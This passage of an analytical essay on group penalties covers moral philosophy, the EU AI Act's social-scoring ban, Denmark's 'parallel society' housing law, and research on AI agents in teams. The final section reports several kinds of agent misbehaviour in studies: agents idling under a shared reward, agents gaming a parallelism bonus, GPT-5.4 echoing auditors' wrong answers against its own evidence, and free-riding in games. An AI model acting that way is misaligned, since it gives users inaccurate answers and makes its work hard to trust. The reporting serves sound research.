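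Feinberg also thought that a group can be at fault when no member is. Passengers in a train carriage could overpower a lone armed robber by rushing him together, but none of them has a duty to stand up alone and be shot. Some bad team scores may be like this. A team might have avoided its breaches if everyone had refused an unsafe rota on the same day, but it would be harsh to blame any one worker for not refusing alone.

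Defenders of group penalties can also point to their good effects, as Levinson does. Those effects should be compared with those of the next best rule, not with having no rule at all. If docking Tom alone would prevent as many breaches, the firm gains no safety by keeping the other £800, and the experiments on collective sanctions give little reason to expect that peer policing would prevent more.

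The usual objection to this view is that it would permit punishing innocent people whenever that had better results overall. John Rawls, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), replied that a utilitarian, who judges by consequences, should assess the whole practice rather than each punishment. If officials could secretly punish innocent people, nobody would know whether a convicted man had done anything, or who would be next. But the warehouse rule is public, so Rawls's reply gives Tom's colleagues little help. They have to point to the rule's other harms, such as their resentment and the temptation to hide the next breach.

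In *Holding Groups Responsible* (2004), the political philosopher David Miller describes a factory that pollutes a river and is owned and run by its employees. A minority of them wanted a cleaner process but lost the vote. Miller thinks the minority should share the cost of the clean-up, because they have benefited from the business and had a fair say in its decisions. Tom's colleagues had no say over the bonus scheme and gained nothing from his shortcut. If the five had designed the scheme themselves and shared the savings from fewer accidents, docking all five would be much easier to defend.

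### Conditions the views partly share

The views agree more about when a group penalty is tolerable than about why.

| Condition | If only fault justifies a penalty | If members may pay without blame | If good effects justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members could leave | Matters little, since staying is not an offence | Staying is some sign of acceptance, if leaving is affordable | Mixed, because careful members may leave first |
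| They could have prevented the act | Needed, because failing to act can be a fault | Needed, as reasonable control | Useful, but an offender's concern for colleagues may be enough |
| They share in the gains | Irrelevant to guilt | A strong reason to share the costs | Helps members to accept the scheme |
| They know the rule | Needed for most kinds of fault | Needed, as fair warning | Needed, because an unknown threat deters nobody |
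| They can contest the score | Needed, or people may pay for a breach that never happened | Needed for the same reason | Needed, because errors weaken the incentive |

On every view, it matters that people know the rule and can contest their group's score, so an operator who provides neither has very little defence for a group penalty. It also matters whether people could have prevented the act, though less on views that consider only effects. In Schild and colleagues' lying experiments, a collective threat reduced dishonesty even though nobody could have stopped anyone else from lying.

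The freedom to leave is the condition that operators can most easily exaggerate, because an employee who leaves gives up a wage. Leaving also does not undo a penalty already imposed.

A group score is harder to contest than an individual one. Tom's colleagues can all prove that they wore their seat belts, but that doesn't change the score, because it depends on Tom. To contest it, they would have to see the video of him, and he may reasonably object. The team could instead elect a representative to examine the evidence on everyone's behalf.

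### What the EU AI Act prohibits

European law has one rule aimed at scoring that expressly mentions groups, the ban on social scoring in the EU's AI Act. Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify "natural persons or groups of persons", where natural persons are human beings as opposed to companies. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban, but it is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

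Suppose a city uses an AI system to rate every housing block once a year, based on residents' late library books, parking fines and rubbish left out on the wrong day. The city then puts the lowest-rated blocks at the back of the queue for repairs. The ban applies only if the answer to every question below is yes.

- **Is it an AI system that somebody is selling, putting into service or using?** The city's system is. England's 2020 grading model and Microsoft's Copilot benchmarks, as plain statistics and arithmetic, would fail here.
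- **Does it evaluate or classify people or groups over a period of time, from their social behaviour or personal characteristics?** The score may be a number, a ranking or a label. The Commission reads "a certain period of time" as excluding a one-off rating from a single context. The city's yearly rating draws on many months of conduct, so it qualifies.
- **Does the score lead, or could it lead, to worse treatment of a kind that the Act forbids?** Treatment is "unfavourable" if people fare worse than others, even without any particular harm, and "detrimental" if they suffer harm.

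The Act forbids two kinds of worse treatment, and either is enough. The first is treatment in a social context unrelated to where the data came from. The Commission's examples include a welfare agency that looks for fraud by considering the nationality of a claimant's spouse or whether the claimant has an internet connection. The second is treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour or its gravity, such as a municipality withdrawing benefits from people who return library books late. The city's scheme does both, because library records have nothing to do with repairs and leaving someone with a leaking roof is out of proportion to returning a book late.

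The score must play a sufficiently important part in the treatment, but it need not be the only cause. The organisation that produces the score may be different from the one that acts on it. If a regulator investigates, the supplier and the user must each show that the practice is legitimate. Scoring for a specific lawful purpose with relevant data remains legal, so an insurer may charge a policyholder more if a device in his car shows that he speeds, provided the increase is proportionate.

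### Must the person harmed be the person scored?

The Act refers to harm to "certain natural persons or groups of persons" and does not require them to be the people the system scored. The European Commission describes the harm more narrowly, as falling on "the evaluated person or group of persons". The difference is unimportant for most group scores. For example, a resident who returns her books on time still belongs to the block the city rated, so the ban can protect her on either reading.

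The difference between the Act's wording and the Commission's description could matter for people who were not scored themselves. If a landlord refuses a woman a flat because of her brother's score, the Act's wording could cover her, but under the Commission's description she is not the person evaluated. The Commission does accept that rewarding some people can count as treating others unfavourably, for instance when a score gives somebody priority for housing. This protects at least some people who lose out because of another person's score.

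The ban does not normally cover a score for a company or a town, even if the score affects people indirectly, for example by determining the town's budget. But the Commission says the ban may apply if the score combines evaluations of individual people's behaviour and directly affects those people, such as all the employees of a company or the students of a school. A European version of Amazon's scorecard for delivery companies could plausibly be covered, because it combines AI judgements of individual drivers and can affect their bonus pay.

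The scorecard would probably pass the test of context, since driving data would be affecting pay for driving. The dispute would be over whether the penalty is proportionate. The Act prohibits treatment of persons or groups that is disproportionate to "their social behaviour", but does not make clear whether a team's penalty should be compared with the team's conduct or with each member's. Six events may justify a smaller bonus for everyone if the team's conduct counts, but if each member's does, a driver with no events has done nothing to justify a penalty. The Commission's guidelines favour the second reading, since they weigh the effect on "the person concerned" against the gravity of that person's behaviour. But they also list specific employee evaluations among the practices that may be lawful, which an employer would certainly cite.

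Nobody seems to have tested the point. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban on social scoring since August 2025, but *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an undated analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports that none had announced any action under it by the time of writing.

#### Forecasts about people and about places

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of personal data, or on assessing personality traits and characteristics. The Act's reason is that people should be held responsible for what they do, not for what software predicts they will do. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires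 trained people to oversee them.

The European Commission lists place-based crime prediction as outside this ban, so a European police force could use boxes like PredPol's to plan patrols. The Commission takes a different view once someone applies a group's profile to a particular person, because that counts as profiling the person. The Act's examples of personal characteristics include where somebody lives. Software that rated a man as a likely burglar only because he lived in one of those boxes would therefore probably be illegal, although the map would not be. The Commission gives the similar example of police software that rates children as likely offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high rating.

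This leaves residents of a marked square with little protection from the Act. The social-scoring ban is unlikely to help them, because a crime map rates places. The Commission also accepts police scoring that uses relevant data and leads to proportionate treatment. Residents would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or police powers.

### Why data-protection law fits group scores badly

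The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which it defines as information about an identified or identifiable person, so it does not cover a truly anonymous average. Suppose an employer withholds a bonus from a team of ten because only 40 per cent of them used an AI assistant. Each member can ask for her own record and have mistakes in it corrected. But suppose the employer wrongly recorded two of her colleagues as non-users, and the true figure is 60 per cent. She loses the bonus even though her own record is accurate, and she has no right to see her colleagues' records or have them corrected.

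The GDPR does apply before and after the averaging. The employer needs a lawful basis for collecting the ten records, and the law applies again when somebody attaches the group's figure to a named person. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice considered a score that used the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate whether someone would repay a loan. The court held that this was profiling, and that producing the score could count as an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. As FPF notes, the court later held in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people subject to such decisions have a right to meaningful information about how the score was produced. A worker whose pay fell automatically because of a team score might use these rulings to demand an explanation, but getting one would not make the group penalty unlawful.

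Privacy safeguards can make matters worse for members. Removing names and raising the minimum group size make the figures harder to trace to anyone, as data-protection law encourages. But these steps also make it harder for members to check the score, and they don't reduce the penalty.

Some scholars have therefore proposed rights or protections for groups. In *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* (2014), the philosopher Luciano Floridi compared most people to sardines and the data collector to a fisherman after the whole shoal, so that protecting each fish separately misses the danger. A 2017 collection, *Group Privacy*, edited by Linnet Taylor, Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, developed the idea. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero (2016) made the more practical proposal that organisations assess how their data use affects groups, with the people affected represented and public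 authorities supervising.

It is unclear who would exercise a right held by a group. German law lets a works council speak for employees on monitoring, and the GDPR lets non-profit bodies bring complaints for people who authorise them. But the residents of a square on a police map were not a group until the software drew the square, and they may not all want the same thing. Mantelero's approach suits them better than a group right, because an operator can assess the harm to people who have never met.

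### Denmark's lists of "parallel societies"

Denmark's government scores neighbourhoods openly, using official statistics and no AI, and attaches heavy consequences to the results. Every December the housing ministry publishes lists of public-housing estates. An estate with at least 1,000 residents is a "disadvantaged area" if it fails two or more of four tests, on employment, criminal convictions, education and income. It is a "parallel society" if more than half of its residents are also immigrants from non-Western countries or their descendants. After five years in that category it becomes a "transformation area". The main consequence is that the landlord must plan to reduce ordinary family public housing to at most 40 per cent of the estate's homes by 2030, as Denmark's Eastern High Court explained when it referred questions about the law to the EU's Court of Justice (Østre Landsret,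 2023). Landlords can do this by selling, demolishing or converting flats, which may mean ending tenancies.

A tenant with a job, a degree and no criminal record can lose her home under this law because of statistics about her neighbours. She knows the rule because the government publishes it, but she cannot change where her neighbours were born, get them jobs or undo their convictions. She also gains little from living in a listed area. Members of a group are supposed to be able to escape a group penalty by leaving, but she cannot, because the penalty is having to leave her home.

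#### Getting off the list

The Copenhagen Star's *Number of parallel societies in Denmark continues to decline* (2026) reports that the lists published on 1 December contained four parallel societies and six disadvantaged areas, down from 29 and 43 in 2018. Danish politicians see the decline as a success. It may well reflect real improvements, but the count cannot show how much residents' lives have changed, because an estate can also leave the list by housing different people or fewer of them.

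Suppose an estate has 2,000 residents, of whom 1,040 (52 per cent) count as non-Western. If 80 of those 1,040 leave and their flats stay empty, the share falls to exactly half (960 of 1,920) and the estate is no longer classed as a parallel society, even if nobody who stayed has found a job or earned more. The threshold of 1,000 residents creates the same temptation to move people out.

One estate, Nøjsomhed in Helsingør, north of Copenhagen, did fall below it. The estate went on the list in 2018. According to B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026), its landlord, the housing association Boliggården, adopted a plan the next year to get rid of the label, and in January 2020 told tenants on seven staircases that they would have to move so that it could rebuild. The association ended 91 leases. MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz* (2026) reports that the rebuilding took the estate below 1,000 residents.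 The government scored the estate but left the landlord to decide how to improve the score and which households had to move, much as Amazon leaves its contractors to decide how to deal with their drivers.

More than a thousand residents of Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen have had to move, according to Gammelgaard's *Ekspert advarer mod dansk parallelsamfundslov* (2026).

#### What the courts decided

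EU law already protected people from some group penalties based on ethnicity. In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at eye level elsewhere, because it suspected tampering there. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained. The Court of Justice held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. A tenant of any origin can therefore complain of ethnic discrimination aimed at her estate.

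The Danish law also reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, through five sets of proceedings about Mjølnerparken and Ringparken, an estate in Slagelse, according to the European Database of Asylum Law's *CJEU*. The ruling of 18 December 2025, summarised in the court's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), left the law in place. The Danish courts must decide whether the "non-Western" criterion treats people differently because of the ethnic origin of most residents of their area, so that they fare worse than residents of comparable areas where the "non-Western" share is 50 per cent or less. The court added that ethnic origin depends on several factors, including nationality, religion, language and culture, and that nationality or country of birth alone is not enough to establish it.

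Denmark's Supreme Court (Højesteret) had paused seven cases from Nøjsomhed in December 2022 to wait for that ruling. On 23 November 2026 it decided them for the landlord. Its notice of the judgment, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), states that the law's use of the criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination. The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, a Reuters report, adds that the judges regarded the criterion as neutral and not as a measure of ethnic origin. The judges said that even if Boliggården had been trying to bring the non-Western share down to 50 per cent, that would not have been direct discrimination, because the criterion was lawful. They also found no evidence that the evictions had disadvantaged particular ethnic groups.

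The judgment is easier to follow if one compares individuals, because "non-Western" covers people from dozens of countries with no single language, religion or culture, and the landlord emptied whole staircases regardless of who lived there. The EU court, however, described a comparison between areas. It noted that a tenant in a listed estate faces a greater risk of losing her home than a tenant in an equally poor and crime-ridden estate with fewer non-Western residents. The Danish court could accept that and still rule for the landlord, since it held that the criterion does not track ethnicity. The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, said that the court had looked more at the wording of the law than at how it worked in practice. Frederik Waage, a law professor at the University of Southern Denmark, said that the EU ruling had given Danish courts some leeway and that they were taking full advantage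 of it.

The proceedings about Mjølnerparken and Ringparken went back to the Eastern High Court. International IDEA's *CJEU preliminarily rules that Public Housing Law may be discriminatory* (2025) explains that the EU court's interpretation binds the High Court. However, the High Court will find it hard to depart from the Supreme Court's view that the criterion is neutral.

Coming off the list does not necessarily let residents keep their homes, either. Sundparken, an estate in Horsens, came off both lists on 1 December 2026, and the next day Politiken's *Boligområdet blev pillet af 'ghettolisten'* (2026) reported that residents there would still have to move.

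## Do AI agents slack off when they work as a team?

A tenant can lose her home, or a warehouse worker his bonus, because of what other people in the group did, but an AI agent has nothing like that to lose. When a developer runs one set of tests on a program that several agents wrote together, the result affects the agents only if the developer uses it to train them, which changes how the underlying model behaves on later tasks. Otherwise the result doesn't change the model, and the developer rewrites the agents' instructions or switches to another model.

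Even so, researchers report that agents in teams "free-ride", "loaf" and show a "bystander effect". They use these words for three different situations.

| Situation | What looks like slacking | Is there an incentive for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains several agents on one shared reward | One agent learns to contribute almost nothing | Yes, in the reward used for training |
| A researcher tells an agent that it has teammates | The agent reasons less, or gives up its own answer for theirs | No, it gains nothing by doing so |
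| A researcher puts agents in a game with payoffs | An agent keeps its tokens and shares in what others pay in | Yes, in the rules of the game |

Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people try less hard in a group than alone. In a 1979 experiment by Bibb Latané and colleagues, blindfolded students wearing headphones shouted as loudly as they could, and they made less noise when they believed others were shouting with them. Shouting less saved the students effort, but a language model does not get tired, and its operator bears the whole cost of the text it generates. A developer who finds an agent doing very little should therefore look for other explanations first.

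### Working out who earned what

Credit assignment means working out how much each member contributed to a shared result. Suppose agent A writes a program, agent B reviews it and agent C also takes part. A alone scores 60 on the tests, and A and B together score 90. Any team without A scores 0, and adding C never changes the score. The full team therefore scores 90, and a developer could divide the credit in several ways.

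| Credit given to each agent | A | B | C | Total | Team runs needed | What B loses by doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| Whole score to everyone | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 | 1 | 30 |
| Marginal contribution | 90 | 30 | 0 | 120 | 4 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 75 | 15 | 0 | 90 | 7 | 15 |

An agent's marginal contribution is the amount by which the score falls when the developer removes that agent from the full team. Removing A lowers the score from 90 to 0, and removing B lowers it from 90 to 60. The contributions add up to 120, more than the team scored, because B's 30 points depend on A and the method counts them for both agents.

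The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this double counting. It credits each agent with the rise in the score when that agent joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Three agents can join in six orders. A joins before B in three of them and gets 60 each time, and joins after B in the other three and gets 90, so its average is 75. B gets 30 when A is already there and nothing otherwise, so its average is 15.

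Shapley values are arguably the fairest division, since they add up to the score and give C nothing, but they are not the best incentive. B would lose only 15 by doing nothing, although the team would lose 30. Shapley values also take many runs to calculate, because the developer needs a score for every possible combination of agents. That means 7 runs for three agents and 1,023 for ten. Marginal contributions for ten agents need 11 runs, and an equal split needs one. Because a language model can give different answers to the same request, a developer would have to repeat each run several times to get a dependable figure.

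Holmström's proof that no sharing rule works assumes that the shares add up to the output. A firm that paid marginal contributions in this example would have to find another 30. But a training reward is only a number, so a developer can give out 120 points, or 270, for a result worth 90. If every agent receives the whole score, B loses the full 30 by idling, without the dilution that makes a bakery assistant slack off. Agents trained this way still become lazy, so their laziness must have another cause.

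### Agents that learn to do little

Researchers saw this problem before they built teams of language models. In 2018, Peter Sunehag and colleagues described a "lazy agent" in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by strengthening whatever behaviour earned a reward. When two agents shared a reward and one had learned to play a game fairly well, the other could learn to do nothing, because its clumsy early attempts hindered its partner.

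The same thing could happen to B. Suppose that A scores 60 alone and that B's first reviews introduce errors that bring the score down to 40. The shared reward is then 60 when B stays silent and 40 when it speaks, so training strengthens its silence. B stops helping because its early reviews made the result worse, not because it is saving effort, and it never gets the practice that would have raised the score to 90.

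Sunehag and colleagues addressed this problem by training a system to split the team's value into a part for each agent. Other researchers compared the team's reward with an estimate of what it would have been if one agent had acted differently. The difference is close to that agent's marginal contribution.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in a system of language models called ReMA. Two agents take turns, with one planning how to solve a mathematics problem and the other carrying out the steps. The developers reward every turn according to whether the final answer is right. After training, the second agent often just summarised or copied the planner's text, and sometimes wrote nothing.

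To measure this, the researchers blocked the model's access to one step of the conversation and recorded how much its prediction of the next step changed. Before training, both agents' steps had a considerable effect on the prediction. After training, the planner's steps had a far larger effect than its partner's.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0 per cent and the trained pair 74.4 per cent, a difference of three problems. Telling the agents to avoid trivial replies raised the trained pair's score to 75.6 per cent. Training did not improve the pair's accuracy here, but the scores are far too close to show that laziness reduced it. The evidence for laziness comes from the measurement of influence.

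Zhang and colleagues trace part of the cause to the training formula, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the attempt. Suppose two successful attempts begin the same way, but one takes two turns and the other takes six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one, so training strengthens each turn in the short one three times as much. Lazy conversations tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula favoured them.

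This explanation is plausible but incomplete. By the same arithmetic, training discourages a short failed attempt three times as strongly as a long one, which favours longer attempts, although Zhang and colleagues say that it penalises short failures less. When they removed the division, the laziness decreased but did not go away. They then added a reward for steps that influenced what followed. They considered it infeasible to compute true Shapley values, which would have required rerunning each conversation many times during training, so they grouped steps that expressed similar ideas and averaged their influence.

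The comparison with human free-riding is also weak here because ReMA's two agents are the same model with different instructions, and training on one role changes the other. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so the idle agent has not shifted a burden onto a rival. Training with the developers' formula led the shared model to finish early.

A similar fault appears when developers reward the use of a team. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reviews published training methods and lists free-riding under a shared reward among the recurring failures. Another is "pseudo-parallelism", in which a lead agent starts sub-agents that do no useful work because the reward includes a bonus for working in parallel. The medical-device company whose employees padded their AI queries to reach a quota had a similar problem, because it also rewarded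 activity that was easy to count.

### Agents that defer to their colleagues

The bystander effect is people's tendency to help less in an emergency when others are present. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, looked for a similar effect in 22,500 runs with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to find an identification number by following three linked facts through a log full of irrelevant entries. Every prompt also contained a wrong number, presented as a preliminary guess.

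In some runs the researchers told the model that a team of named AI auditors would check its answer. When they mentioned one auditor, they gave no hint of its opinion. When they mentioned two, three or five, they added that the auditors had all agreed on the wrong number. The auditors existed only in the prompt.

| Correct answers, with text from a software benchmark as background | No auditors | One, with no stated view | Two who agree | Five who agree |
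|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the models were loafing, even one auditor should have made them try less, but in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text, one auditor changed accuracy by at most four percentage points. In the ninth, GPT-5.4 with a set of conversations as background, accuracy fell from 98 to 25 per cent, although the model adopted the wrong number in only 7 per cent of runs. That could be something like loafing. In the other eight, accuracy fell when the researchers announced that the auditors agreed.

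Loafing should also get worse as a group grows, but accuracy was usually lowest with two auditors and recovered somewhat with three or five. This test is rough because the mix of auditors changed along with their number.

GPT-5.4's written reasoning also suggests conformity rather than idleness. With five auditors in the software setting, its reasoning scored 3.56 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts, but only 37 per cent of its answers were right. In many runs it had evidently found the evidence and then reported the auditors' number anyway. This is closer to the behaviour in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people agreed with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line.

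Shehata and Li's experiment doesn't support their general warning that reviewers can make a system worse once there are two or more of them. They never tested one auditor alone endorsing the wrong number, so the harm may start at two only because that is where they introduced the endorsement. Every auditor with a stated view was also wrong. A review team that is usually right might raise accuracy if the model defers to it in the same way.

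The results also depend heavily on the wording and the model. Reversing the order of the two auditors changed accuracy by up to 24 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave way in the settings above, and with the conversations as background, it scored about 50 per cent whether or not the prompt mentioned auditors.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which agents had real colleagues. Agents built on 13 different models each chose four songs from 48 new ones, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some saw how many recommendations earlier agents had given each song. The researchers compared the results with the choices of agents who saw no counts, and with a well-known experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar music.

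Seeing the counts moved the models' recommendations further from their independent choices than it had moved people's. By the researchers' measure, the average shift was about nine times the human figure when the songs appeared in random order, and four times when the most popular came first. The comparison is rough because the people heard the songs and the models only read the words. Models trained to reason at length before answering shifted less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

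Every agent in this experiment had to assess four songs, so it could not save work by agreeing with the others. Conformity is still a serious problem for group scoring, because 20 agents that copy the first one's mistake will look unanimous.

### Why more agents can add so little

A developer might also suspect slacking when a large team achieves little more than a small one. The French engineer Max Ringelmann reported in 1913 that people pulling a rope together pull less per person as the group grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studies teams of up to 30 agents that answered questions, read one another's answers and then revised their own.

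They measured how many independent opinions a team was worth. If N agents' answers have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means that the answers are independent and 1 that they are always the same, the effective size of the team is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 30 agents and a correlation of 0.85, this gives 30/25.65, or about 1.2 independent agents. The researchers found roughly the same number when 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, debated difficult multiple-choice questions. On mathematics problems with open answers, 30 debating agents were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, whereas 30 agents that only reconsidered their own answers were equivalent to about six.

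Debate did not produce more right answers than self-revision either. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 10 per cent to between 26 and 28 per cent with both. When the researchers replaced colleagues' answers with irrelevant text from other problems, the effective team size was about the same as with self-revision. So self-revision seems to explain the gain, and debate mainly made the answers more alike.

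None of this is slacking, since every agent answered every question and copies of one model often agree before they exchange a word. Bertalanič and Fortuna say that their analogy with Ringelmann concerns the shape of the curve and that they do not claim to have found social loafing. They also compare the agents' curves with those for people pulling ropes or shouting, and find that efficiency falls more steeply for agents. But the human studies measured force or noise and theirs measured the variety of answers, so the comparison gives little evidence about who tries harder.

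Agreement isn't always a fault, because copies of a model that gets most questions right will agree most of the time. Where agents are often wrong, mixing three families of models helped more than changing how the agents communicated. It raised the ceiling on the effective team size from about 1.2 to 1.9 for the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 for the mathematics. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, though a limited check with one of Google's lighter Gemini models also found highly redundant answers.

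Some work also can't be shared out. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, s workers can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Five workers can finish a job that is 90 per cent parallel about 3.6 times as fast as one worker. If only 20 per cent of the job is parallel, they can finish it only 1.2 times as fast, because most of them spend most of the time waiting. An operator who divided 1.2 by five would calculate that each worker produced 24 per cent of what one could do alone, and might wrongly conclude that they were all slacking off.

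Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming subtasks that depended on one another to varying degrees, and assigned the subtasks in advance. The teams sped up most on sets with few dependencies and hardly at all on those with many. Even on the easily divided work, teams of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the theoretical limit on speedup, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall measurably short. Differences in response times may account for some of the gap, so it does not establish that the agents slacked off.

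### Agents that keep their tokens

Economists' public-goods games come closer to free-riding in the ordinary sense. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of such a game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared a pool, each token an agent put in returned about 0.23 tokens to that agent and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Agents could also choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not.

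| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riders (contributed 5 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

People in the 2006 experiment on which the researchers based the game contributed 18.3. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate worse than conventional ones, and their averages support this. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, so it is hard to attribute the difference to reasoning itself. All these models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

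The agents also enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished about five times for every three rewards they gave. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o nearly always chose the group that allowed sanctions but almost never punished anyone, so their high contributions are not evidence that peer policing works among agents.

The comparison with human players is imperfect because a student in Chapkovski's laboratory stood to lose something by contributing, whereas an agent's tokens are words in a prompt and nothing happens to the model when it has many of them. The researchers also deliberately gave the agents no goal, so each model had to infer one. A model trained on a lot of economics may play like a textbook profit-maximiser, and one trained to be agreeable may do the opposite.

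Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, raise the related objection that models may have learned good strategies for standard games from their training data, so their cooperation may reflect memory more than judgement. In their study, agents harvest a shared resource without knowing the payoff formula. The agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and they propose and vote on rules. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and learning from successful peers can produce cooperation, but that models differ in how well they sustain it.

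An agent's goal usually comes from a user. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, under instructions to be either group-minded or selfish. The models turned their strategies into code, which let the researchers run groups of up to 256 players. In the public-goods game, contributions doubled and all players shared them, so each unit contributed returned half a unit to the contributor in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

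The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users whose agents had earned more.

| After many rounds of copying | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
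| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best. Larger groups did much worse in all three games, for much the same reason that a bonus shared by 50 teachers should motivate each of them less than one shared by five shop assistants. By contrast, some groups of four consisted entirely of cooperators and did well enough for others to copy them.

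The comparison with people is strongest here, but partly because simulated people make the decisive choice. The agents did roughly what their users asked, and users who asked for selfishness did well. Because the strategies were fixed and the agents could not communicate, the simulation leaves out most of what might help a large group cooperate. Willis and colleagues found that the results changed with how strongly users favoured successful peers, although larger groups still did worse.

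Groups sometimes failed without any selfish members. When 64 of Gemini's strategies shared a resource, welfare reached only about 50 per cent even if all of them were group-minded. An operator who saw that score could easily suspect free-riding when there was none.

### Will agents police one another?

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) is the closest test of peer policing among agents. It used a version of the video game Overcooked in which four agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, run a kitchen, chat as they work and try to serve as many soups as possible in three minutes. In most of the 720 games, the researchers gave one agent, Player 2, hidden instructions to misbehave about 30 per cent of the time.

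Player 2 misbehaved in one of three ways. The "Reneger" promised to do one thing and did another. The "Misallocator" took over other players' jobs. The "Disruptor" left ingredients on inconvenient tables, so the harm appeared later and elsewhere.

| Player 2's misbehaviour | Games in which a teammate singled out Player 2 | Games in which one message did so and also described the problem |
|---|---|---|
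| Reneger | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% |

The teams nearly always directed a complaint or request at Player 2, but they clearly recovered only from the Reneger. A broken promise is easy to check, because a player says that the tomatoes are on their way and the pot stays empty. With the Disruptor, teammates saw that ingredients were missing but did not connect this with what Player 2 had done several steps earlier, and they often repeated the same request. The 97 per cent figure is a generous measure of detection, since it includes messages that merely asked Player 2 to bring something.

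Levinson's argument for collective sanctions depends on members being able to identify an offender and control him. The agents often identified the offender, but they couldn't control it, because the researchers had fixed Player 2's conduct and no message from a teammate could change it. Teams recovered by working around Player 2. In almost half of the corrective messages in the Reneger games, the speaker said it would do the job itself. People do this too, and it is one way free-riders get away with it. The experiment also had no collective penalty, so it can't show whether a threat to the whole team would make agents more vigilant.

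Greater vigilance had a drawback in any case. Half the teams had instructions to point out bottlenecks, and the other half had stronger instructions to work out who was responsible and tell that player what to do.

| Average soups served | Milder instructions | Stronger instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody misbehaving | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

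When no agent was misbehaving, the stronger instructions cut output by 37.5 per cent. The agents treated ordinary delays as somebody's fault, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. Duell and colleagues saw a similar problem among people, who often punished members who had contributed because the punishers had poor information.

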